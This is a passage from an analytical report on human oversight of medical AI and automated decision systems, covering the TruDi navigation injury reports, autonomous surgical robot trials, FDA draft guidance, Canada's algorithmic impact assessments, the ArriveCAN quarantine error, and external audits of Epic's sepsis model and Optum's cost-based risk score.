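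Moon Surgical's Maestro goes a little further, with software that recognises the surgical instruments in the picture and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. Camera control is a sensible place to start because a camera pointing the wrong way does not cut the patient, and the error is obvious, as Bainbridge recommended failures should be. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that automatic camera control, tested throughout complete operations on living subjects, gave a better view and a lower reported workload than a human assistant.

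The scale ranks robots by how much they do without the surgeon. It doesn't measure how much the surgeon relies on software for information. A navigation system moves nothing, so it would rank at or below level 0. Yet a surgeon who follows a wrong position on its screen can do as much damage as a robot that moves by itself.

### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System helps ear, nose and throat surgeons operate on the sinuses, which lie close to the brain and to major arteries. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

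A Reuters investigation from February 2026 examined what followed. Tuoi Tre News carried it as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In TruDi's roughly three years on the market before the change, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025.

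Most of these injuries allegedly occurred when the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph says in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon during an operation in June 2022 in which a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, was injured. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of a similar operation in May 2023. She alleges in her lawsuit that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

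Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and the system in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and the cases were ongoing when it published.

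### A surgeon who relies on the same screen

In each of these operations, a fully qualified surgeon was holding the instrument and could have stopped at any moment, so the surgeon had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. It is less certain that the surgeon had epistemic access. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that, by the surgeon's own records, he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and if that is right, the surgeon had no reason to stop.

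The surgeon's check also depends on the software. If an instrument is touching an artery but the screen shows them a centimetre apart, a surgeon who judges the distance from the screen will make the same error as the software. Telling the surgeon to be more careful would change little, because the surgeon would still be relying on the wrong image.

Surgeons can check the navigation display against their knowledge of the anatomy and the resistance they feel from bone. They can also touch a landmark that the camera shows clearly and see whether the display agrees. This landmark test should expose a display that is wrong from the start, but it is less likely to expose an error that develops later or affects only a deeper area out of the camera's sight. A fresh scan during the operation or a separate position sensor would be a better check, because neither depends on the display being right.

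A hospital that also wanted an independent view of the product should have asked someone other than the surgeon who performed both operations. A federal database shows that Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The payments are not evidence that he overlooked a fault. Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that he warned the company of unresolved problems before it added the AI, though Reuters could not confirm this.

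### What the incident reports cannot establish

The rise from 8 reports to at least 100 does not by itself show that AI made the product more dangerous.

The incident reports do not include the number of operations, so they cannot show whether the risk per operation changed. Reports rose from eight in about three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in about four years, or 25 a year, which is roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation stayed about the same. If they used it twice as often, that rate more than quadrupled.

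Even an accurate rate of reports would not show how often injuries occur. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about the same incident. Staff may also report more readily once a product has a reputation for problems, while other incidents may never reach the agency. The real number of injuries could therefore be higher or lower than the reports suggest.

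The reports also do not show that the AI was at fault. Acclarent advertised AI features that label anatomy and plan a path, whereas most of the alleged injuries involved a wrong instrument position. TruDi was a navigation system before it had AI, so the fault could lie in the older tracking technology, how staff set up the system, or the new software. Surgeons can also injure an artery in sinus surgery when every instrument works properly.

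Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA about devices on the agency's list of AI products, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports concerned alleged failures of Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors to recognise abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and that some of the others were due to problems displaying data. That may be correct, but the company was judging its own product and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong.

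The TruDi reports are still a good reason to investigate, because so many of the alleged injuries involve the same kind of error. Integra's statement that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries would hold if the AI were harmless, and equally if nobody had collected the right data. An investigator would need the number of operations before and after 2021. The other requirement is a test of the displayed position against the true one on a model head, with the AI features switched on and then off. (Recalls are a separate source of evidence, which the section on external audits covers.)

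### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

Unlike incident reports, laboratory tests let researchers know exactly how many operations the robot attempted and what happened in each, but the conditions are far from those of a hospital.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body (*SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*). The robot performed only one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and then cutting the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder. *ImitateCholec*, which describes a dataset for training such robots, divides this phase into 17 tasks. Some news reports wrongly describe the experiment as a complete gallbladder removal.

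SRT-H runs on a da Vinci robot and uses two AI models. Every three seconds, the first model uses the latest camera images to select the next step, such as placing a second clip. If something has gone wrong, it instead outputs a correction in plain words, such as an instruction to move the right arm to the right. The second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The researchers trained both models on recordings of people operating the robot. In some recordings, the operator deliberately missed a grip or misaligned an instrument and then demonstrated how to recover, according to the *SRT-H* project page.

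The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs without a surgeon having to step in. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot did pause for people to load clips and change tools, which is normally a nurse's job. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

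This result is impressive, but the test was small. A robot that failed in three procedures out of ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. Long operations are also demanding because every task has to succeed. A robot that performed each of 17 tasks correctly 99% of the time and could not recover from mistakes would complete the whole sequence only 84% of the time.

The robot therefore needs to be able to recover from mistakes, but it can do so only when they are reversible. The planner chose the right type of correction 70% of the time. That is good enough for a missed grip, because the robot can look again three seconds later and try something else, but trying again would not help after it had cut the wrong duct. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped when researchers added red dye to imitate blood.

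Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and take over. The experiment did not test how well a surgeon would do this, because no one had to intervene. The robot's self-corrections could make it harder for a surgeon to step in on time. A surgeon would see the robot go slightly wrong about six times per procedure and would usually do best to wait. After twenty procedures, the surgeon would have watched the robot correct about 120 errors, and might then wait too long when it failed to correct one.

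### Live animals and the first patients

Krieger's earlier robot, STAR, performed keyhole surgery on a live pig in 2022, but according to The Robot Report, it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. In 2025, Long and colleagues used a simulation-trained robot in a live animal for three assisting tasks, including picking up gauze and placing clips.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a robot that cut tissue in live animals. They recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, trained a model on 849 of these recordings, and let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits. The arms could cut and seal tissue with electric current (electrosurgery). The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, told the robot which phase of the operation it was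 in, and could take back control at any time.

The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, an automatic limit on the arm's joints stopped it at the handover before it could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up. The three successes involved little more than a minute of independent control on a single day, which is too little to estimate how often such a robot would cause harm.

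The experiment is more informative about how to divide the work between surgeon and robot. The researchers had wanted software to recognise the phase from the camera image, but in an earlier test on a dead rabbit it typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. In the live animals, its estimate matched the surgeon's less than 25% of the time. If the software had chosen the phase, the robot might well have tried to cut before it had a proper hold of the appendix. The surgeon's judgement was indispensable here, and the surgeon had time to make the decision.

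Automatic limits provided the safeguards that required fast reactions. Electric current could flow only if five conditions held, including that the cutting instrument was closed and that an operator had released a safety lock. Software also monitored how far each instrument strained against its entry point in the abdomen, with an emergency stop at 5 millimetres. The figure never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the robot's control, and all the readings above 5 millimetres that day came while a person was steering the arms. However, such limits would not detect that the robot was holding the wrong piece of tissue.

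In the preparatory tests, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator. When they retrained progressively more of the robot's vision model, its predictions of the surgeon's movements became slightly more accurate, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous strain on the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. An assessor who saw only the prediction error would have preferred the more dangerous versions.

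Tests in patients have begun at a lower level of autonomy. Philip Chiu, who heads the medical faculty at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said in December 2026 that his team had started clinical trials of AI-assisted robotic surgery. *Cirurgia robótica avança com IA, mas médicos têm que continuar no controlo* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) reports that he expects AI to automate some routine tasks while the surgeon keeps control and responsibility. Chiu is a clinical partner of a company that makes surgical robots.

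### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit before sale. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers subjects including delays between command and movement, control of the instruments' position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training.

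The FDA's draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to them. The draft does not settle how an autonomous robot should warn the surgeon, hand over control or stop.

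It is also unclear whether the draft applies to products like the robot in the rabbit experiment. That robot moved by itself, so it was autonomous in the ordinary sense, but a surgeon supervised it throughout. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and for answers on animal testing and simulation.

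The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026, with terminology on the agenda. Its notice, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), describes the workshop as a forum for manufacturers, clinicians and patients to exchange ideas about benefits and risks. The notice does not propose rules on supervision, handover or stopping.

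According to Agler, adding autonomy may move a robot from the moderate-risk class, where a maker can often rely on the robot's similarity to an existing product, to the high-risk class, where the maker must show that the device is safe and effective. Agler also recommends tests with users, animals and patients to reduce the new risks.

Those tests should include the takeover. Surgeons will need enough practice to finish by hand, and Nordqvist points out that the routine steps most likely to be automated first are also the ones on which trainees build their skills. Researchers could adapt the planted-error method by making a robot drift towards the wrong duct in an animal organ when the surgeon does not expect it. They would record how many surgeons stopped the robot before it cut and how many then completed the procedure safely. They would also need to count needless takeovers, since a surgeon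 who took control at every small self-correction would catch every error, but the robot would do little of the operation.

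## Impact assessments and their peer review: what the published documents show

Unlike testing, an impact assessment can start before a system is built, while a team is still deciding what its software will do and who will check it. Canada's federal government publishes its assessments. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, officials fill in a scored questionnaire that sets a system's impact level. That level determines whether experts must review the system and whether a person must make the final decision.

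### Canada's scored questionnaire

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, and only when their software makes or supports an administrative decision, one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing an application for a benefit or authorising the sale of a drug. Diagnosis in hospitals, such as a radiologist reading mammograms with AI, falls outside the directive because it is a clinical decision.

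Within its field, the directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. By contrast, some decision-support software can escape regulation under American device law, partly because a doctor can review its recommendations.

The department that wants the software answers the impact assessment questions itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score.

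Suppose a department wants software that reads veterans' medical files and recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. Veterans Affairs Canada has published an assessment of automation for disability benefits, but the scores in the last column are invented for this example.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
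| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 |

A score of 96 out of 169 is 57%, which puts the software in level III, "high impact". If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it has just over 80% and can take the deduction, which lowers the score to 81.6, or 48%, and moves the software to level II. With 61 points, the software would stay in level III.

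The weighting is also open to question. A system that scored the maximum on all 20 impact questions would get only 52 points from them, which is 31% of the total and enough for level II. It would need about 34 more points from the other areas to reach level III. A system that could seriously harm people would probably get many of those points, but the questions about data still carry slightly more weight than the questions about impact.

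Staff who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it makes the system look safer when staff do not know the answer to a risk question.

### What each level requires

The table combines the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 wording, with the newer rules on peer review.

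| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Approval in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | None | The software | None |
| II | 26% to 50% | At least one expert | The software | None |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76% to 100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A person | Treasury Board |

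The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as greater transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set out the proposals, listed no change to the human decision at levels III and IV. For levels I and II, it proposed that a senior official give approval and that staff be able to override the software.

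In the disability example, whether a person must rule on each veteran's claim therefore depends on a single mitigation point. The mitigation questions cover topics such as consultation, data quality, privacy and audit trails. These are worth having, but an officer would not learn from any of them that the software had misread a medical report.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still match the system they built. They must publish the second version, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

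### Who chooses the reviewers and what they see

The department also selects its own reviewers. They can come from other government bodies, universities, civil society groups or private companies, and need about five years' relevant experience. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* counts payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, but the department arranges any payment. The guide suggests choosing people from outside the department, paying their institution where possible, and being wary when two departments review each other's work.

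Reviewers receive the completed questionnaire and supporting documents, which should cover the system's design, its data, its audit trails, the points where people can intervene, and the results of bias tests. They should also have access to the model "where possible". Their first task is to confirm the impact level, and if any answers don't match the evidence, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. This is a useful check on self-scoring, but reviewers need not reproduce the system's outputs, so a review can consist mainly of reading what the department has written about its own software.

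The guide calls for technical and ethical expertise but does not list medicine, although the mix can vary with the project. For the disability software, a department could follow the guide by using a data scientist and an ethicist, neither of whom would know whether the software tends to underrate back injuries.

The report goes to the senior official in charge of the programme, who considers it before launch. Reviewers can call a problem major but cannot block the system. The department must publish the full review before launch, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. The department writes that summary in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages the department to publish a response but does not require one.

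### ArriveCAN and the officer who could not see the error

The best-documented health-related case in Canada is ArriveCAN, an app that decided whether people entering the country during the COVID-19 pandemic were exempt from a 14-day quarantine. The public health agency completed an assessment in October 2021. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness said that this was the only assessment they knew of and that it came a year and a half after the app was introduced.

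The assessment put ArriveCAN in level II. One reason was that a border officer would inspect the papers of any traveller whose proof of vaccination the app did not recognise, so the effect of a mistake would be "both reversible and brief in duration".

In June 2022 an update introduced a fault that affected some people with Apple devices. If they saved the form at a certain point and came back to it later, the app recorded them as not exempt, even though they were fully vaccinated. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains why the officers did not correct this:

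1. Officers worked in a separate program, which made its own calculation and correctly showed these travellers as exempt.
2. The program did not display the app's wrong answer.
3. The app's record changed only if an officer changed something in the separate program, and the officers saw nothing to change.
4. After the travellers had left the border, the app automatically told them to quarantine or risk a fine of up to $5,000.

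About 10,200 people received these orders. The border agency took more than two weeks to identify the fault and another six days to fix it, and almost a month passed before the affected travellers received a correction. The agency had run over 1,800 test cases on the new version and 2,700 to check that older functions still worked. It argued that nobody can find every error in advance. The commissioner agreed, but said there was no evidence that returning to a saved form was unusual, and that the agency had known about the risk of wrong quarantine notices since at least April. The commissioner found that the agency had broken the accuracy rule in Canada's Privacy Act.

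The officers lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because the error was on a screen they never saw. They also lacked causal power, because the app could act without them. Their check nevertheless counted in the assessment as a reason to rate the system less risky. The officers themselves did nothing wrong and were not suffering from automation bias.

The commissioner recommends that a harmful decision take effect only after an identifiable person takes a positive action, such as selecting an option or signing a form, and that the system record the information that person relied on. Hospitals could use the same rule. If the program that sends screening letters kept its own copy of the AI's result, it could send a woman an all-clear letter even though a radiologist had recorded a cancer in another system.

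ArriveCAN was ordinary software, and one failure cannot show how often assessments go wrong. The assessment also came eight months before the faulty version, during a two-and-a-half-year period in which the agency released 177 updates. But the weakness was in the design and did not depend on that fault. An assessor could have found it by asking what the app would do if the officer did nothing.

### What the reviews of the scheme found

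Few assessments exist. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that only the Treasury Board itself had submitted one, and that the defence department had failed to carry one out. The total had reached five by the government's third review in 2022. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 in 2024, nearly half of them about immigration.

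These totals do not give a compliance rate, because nobody has published a count of the systems that should have had an assessment. A 2019–20 government survey documented more than 300 AI projects, but many were experiments or did not involve administrative decisions, and the directive covers only systems developed or bought after April 2020.

The third review is the most candid account of the scheme's early years. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report that does not represent the government's official view, found that:

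- departments had published some assessments only after the systems were in use;
- the directive did not require them to publish anything about peer reviews, or say when a review should take place;
- the questionnaire did not ask why automation was necessary;
- the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive.

They also warned that automation bias could interfere with the human decision required at levels III and IV. The 2023 amendments dealt with the first three points. Departments must now publish the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch, and the questionnaire includes a question about the reasons for automation.

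The fourth review proposed that a senior official sign a statement of compliance for each system, and that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which staff override the software. The record of overrides would be the most useful of these for judging human oversight. It would not show the share of the software's errors that staff catch, because overrides can be wrong and errors that staff accept would not appear in it. But a long period with no recorded overrides would be a good reason to test whether anyone was checking.

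Neither review names a project that an assessment changed or stopped. This is only weak evidence that assessments have no effect, because the public record consists of projects that went ahead. A department that dropped a doubtful project at the design stage would have had nothing to publish.

Research elsewhere gives some reason for doubt. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review covering regulation, the environment and health, reports that officials often start assessments late and do the minimum. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that how well assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) discusses a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José,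 California, and treats how the organisation responds to the evidence as the most important question.

### A British design that controlled access to data

An assessment is harder to ignore if a project needs it to obtain something. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a design for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans on which companies and researchers could train and test AI. Anyone who wanted the data would go through seven steps:

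1. The applicants write down the harms and benefits they foresee, including a worst case.
2. Platform staff filter out unsuitable applications.
3. The applicants present the project to a panel of patients and members of the public, who discuss its possible effects.
4. The applicants revise their assessment in the light of the discussion.
5. A data access committee reads it and grants or refuses access.
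6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The applicants update it as the project develops.

This corrects two weaknesses of the Canadian scheme, because the committee is independent of the applicant and can refuse the application. The patients may also know things that developers don't. For example, a woman who has had breast screening could point out that some women will take an automated all-clear as permission to ignore a new lump.

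However, the committee would have to decide before the product existed, so it could judge the developers' plans but not the software's errors. A company that obtained its scans elsewhere could also avoid the process.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* describes the work with the NHS AI Lab as a trial and discusses what needs to happen before such assessments are used more widely. The design is promising, but there appears to be no published evaluation that reports how many applicants completed all seven steps or whether the committee refused any.

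### Article 27 and the mammogram reader

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as which groups it may affect and the specific risks to those groups. It must also set out the arrangements for human oversight and what the users will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The users must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

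The duty does not extend to AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. Medical devices come under Article 6(1), so the hospital with the mammogram reader would not have to write a fundamental-rights assessment.

Annex III does include some uses in health care. A public hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first would need an assessment, even if the software is also a medical device. So would a public body that uses AI to decide who is eligible for health services. Under Article 27, companies that use AI to price health insurance would also have to assess its effect on people's rights. A hospital would not have to do so for software that looks for cancer.

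Data protection law already requires an impact assessment when an organisation processes health data on a large scale, so the gap is smaller than it looks. That assessment mainly covers risks from the use of personal data, and may include little about whether the software misses more cancers in some groups of women than in others.

Extending Article 27 to every hospital would also produce a lot of repetition. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) piloted a similar assessment, the FRAIA, and recommended better coordination between public bodies that use the same algorithm. It also called for clarity about how the FRAIA relates to the other assessments organisations must do. Forty hospitals using the same AI tool to read mammograms could share most of an assessment, but each would need its own account of its patients, scanners and staffing.

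### The risk file that device law already demands

The manufacturer of the mammogram reader does have to assess the device's risks. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a risk-management system for every device, and manufacturers usually follow the international standard ISO 14971. They identify each hazard, estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risk, and judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. They must revise these estimates using information from actual use. For a product like this one, a notified body examines the file.

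The Regulation also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Manufacturers must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. If the software misses cancers in dense breast tissue, for example, the manufacturer should first try to improve its accuracy on such images. Next, it could have the software flag dense tissue as unsuitable for an automatic all-clear. Only after that should it rely on the manual to tell radiologists to take care.

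The file is only as reliable as its estimates, and the experiments with planted errors show that a plausible estimate can be far off. If a manufacturer assumed that radiologists would catch 90% of the cancers its software missed, but they caught only the 39% measured in Nottingham, about six times as many cancers would go undetected as the manufacturer expected. The Nottingham figure may not hold in a clinic, but a notified body could reasonably ask for the evidence behind the 90%.

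The device file is more closely tied to physical harm and to experience after sale than Canada's questionnaire is. Its examiner can also withhold a certificate, which a Canadian peer reviewer cannot do. But device law does not require the manufacturer to publish the file, so a patient or a local doctor usually cannot read it. The file also describes the device in its intended use, so it cannot reflect conditions at a particular hospital, such as one that gives its radiologists 60 mammograms an hour.

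### Whether assessments protect patients

The best argument for writing an assessment early is that changes are easier to make then. A team that has to explain who will catch the software's errors may find that it has no answer, while it can still redesign the screen or the workflow. If it found this out after launch, it would have to retrain staff and perhaps contact patients.

A published assessment also gives outsiders something to contest. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses the assessments to understand systems that affect, among other things, whether clients can work or must live apart from their families. ArriveCAN's assessment recorded the assumption that an officer's check would make mistakes reversible, so the commissioner could compare that assumption with what happened.

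Critics object that the people who want a system also score it. Canada's peer review reduces this conflict of interest, but the department selects and perhaps pays the reviewers, so they may hesitate to call a problem major. The NHS design and the device file handle the conflict better, because someone outside the project can refuse permission.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, arguing that "impacts" are constructs that assessors choose and measure in place of harms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system that counts as acceptable if its accuracy differs by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. A developer can meet that target without learning what happens to people the system repeatedly fails to recognise. An AI mammogram reader could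 likewise meet a target for equal sensitivity across groups even if the cancers it missed were more aggressive in one group.

No published study appears to link impact assessments to less harm to patients. Canada's 22 assessments could not provide that evidence, because they cover different kinds of decision and few concern health. A health service could test for a link by requiring assessments in some hospitals a year before others and comparing the two groups during that year. Serious injuries would probably be too rare to show a difference, so researchers would do better to count, at each hospital, the wrong AI outputs that reached patients and the design changes that staff made because of the assessment.

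## External audits, certification and monitoring after release

An external auditor who can see medical software's outputs and find out what happened to the patients can check what the software has done, while an impact assessment records what its team expects it to do. Two well-known audits, from 2019 and 2021, examined products already in use across the United States, and each found a serious fault that the maker had not reported.

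### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors can treat it, but it is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

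| University of Michigan, December 2018 to October 2019 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Patient had sepsis and the model raised an alert | 843 |
| Patient had sepsis and the model raised no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. In most of the 843 cases it found, doctors had given antibiotics on time anyway. Only 183 of those patients, or about one for every 38 alerts, had not received them promptly.

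In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why the two AUCs differ. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores from after the clinician had intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

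Ward staff could see the false alarms, but they could hardly have discovered that the model had failed to flag two-thirds of the sepsis cases, because this emerged only from comparing thousands of scores with the final diagnoses. The Michigan team could make that comparison because its hospital was a customer and held both sets of records.

Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests of the model ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

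### Version 2, and the hospitals that kept version 1

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The figures in the second row of the table apply if each hospital sets the alert threshold so that the model finds 60% of sepsis cases.

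| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but the right threshold varied widely. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that hour.

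The new version addressed several criticisms of the old one, so outside testing seems to have helped. But an auditor who publishes a bad result cannot make hospitals replace the software, and in August 2025, four years after the Michigan audit, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

The result of even a careful audit depends on how the auditor defines the disease. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff its scores. The 198,494 visits included 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases of sepsis, depending on which of three established definitions the researchers used, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

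They also checked whether the model flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. When they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under one definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of how many alerts were correct improved. In a similar check at the four health systems, Wong's team found a fall of only 0.01 to 0.03. It is therefore still uncertain how much warning the model gives doctors who are already alert to sepsis.

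### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

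The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Removing the disparity would have raised their share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a measure of need. It did not use race to lower the score. But Black patients received less care, costing about $1,800 less a year than the care of White patients with the same number of conditions, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). The software therefore treated their lower costs as a sign of better health.

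Optum, the developer, repeated the analysis and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that used other measures of need and cut the bias by 84% in their tests. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that there was no problem or stop using the software.

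Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. This defence relies on human oversight and is weak here, because patients who scored below the 55th percentile were not referred to the doctor at all. Doctors reviewing referred patients also would not see that an equally sick White patient had scored higher.

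An audit that tests only the software cannot show whether patients would be better off without it. A better audit would also compare the software with what people do without it. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist, told Nature that in his team's unpublished analyses, machine-learning systems were biased, but less so than the people making the same decisions.

In both cases the main fault was the developers' choice of what to predict. An auditor who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis, or Optum's decision to predict cost, could have confirmed that the model predicted its target reasonably well and still missed the problem.

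### What auditors can learn with more access

| What the auditor has | What it can reveal | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies | Whether anyone tested the product, and on which patients | How it performs on other patients |
| The product and a set of test cases | Accuracy on those cases, including by patient group | How it performs in everyday use |
| A hospital's stored scores and patient records | Missed cases, false alarms and drift | Often, the reason for them |
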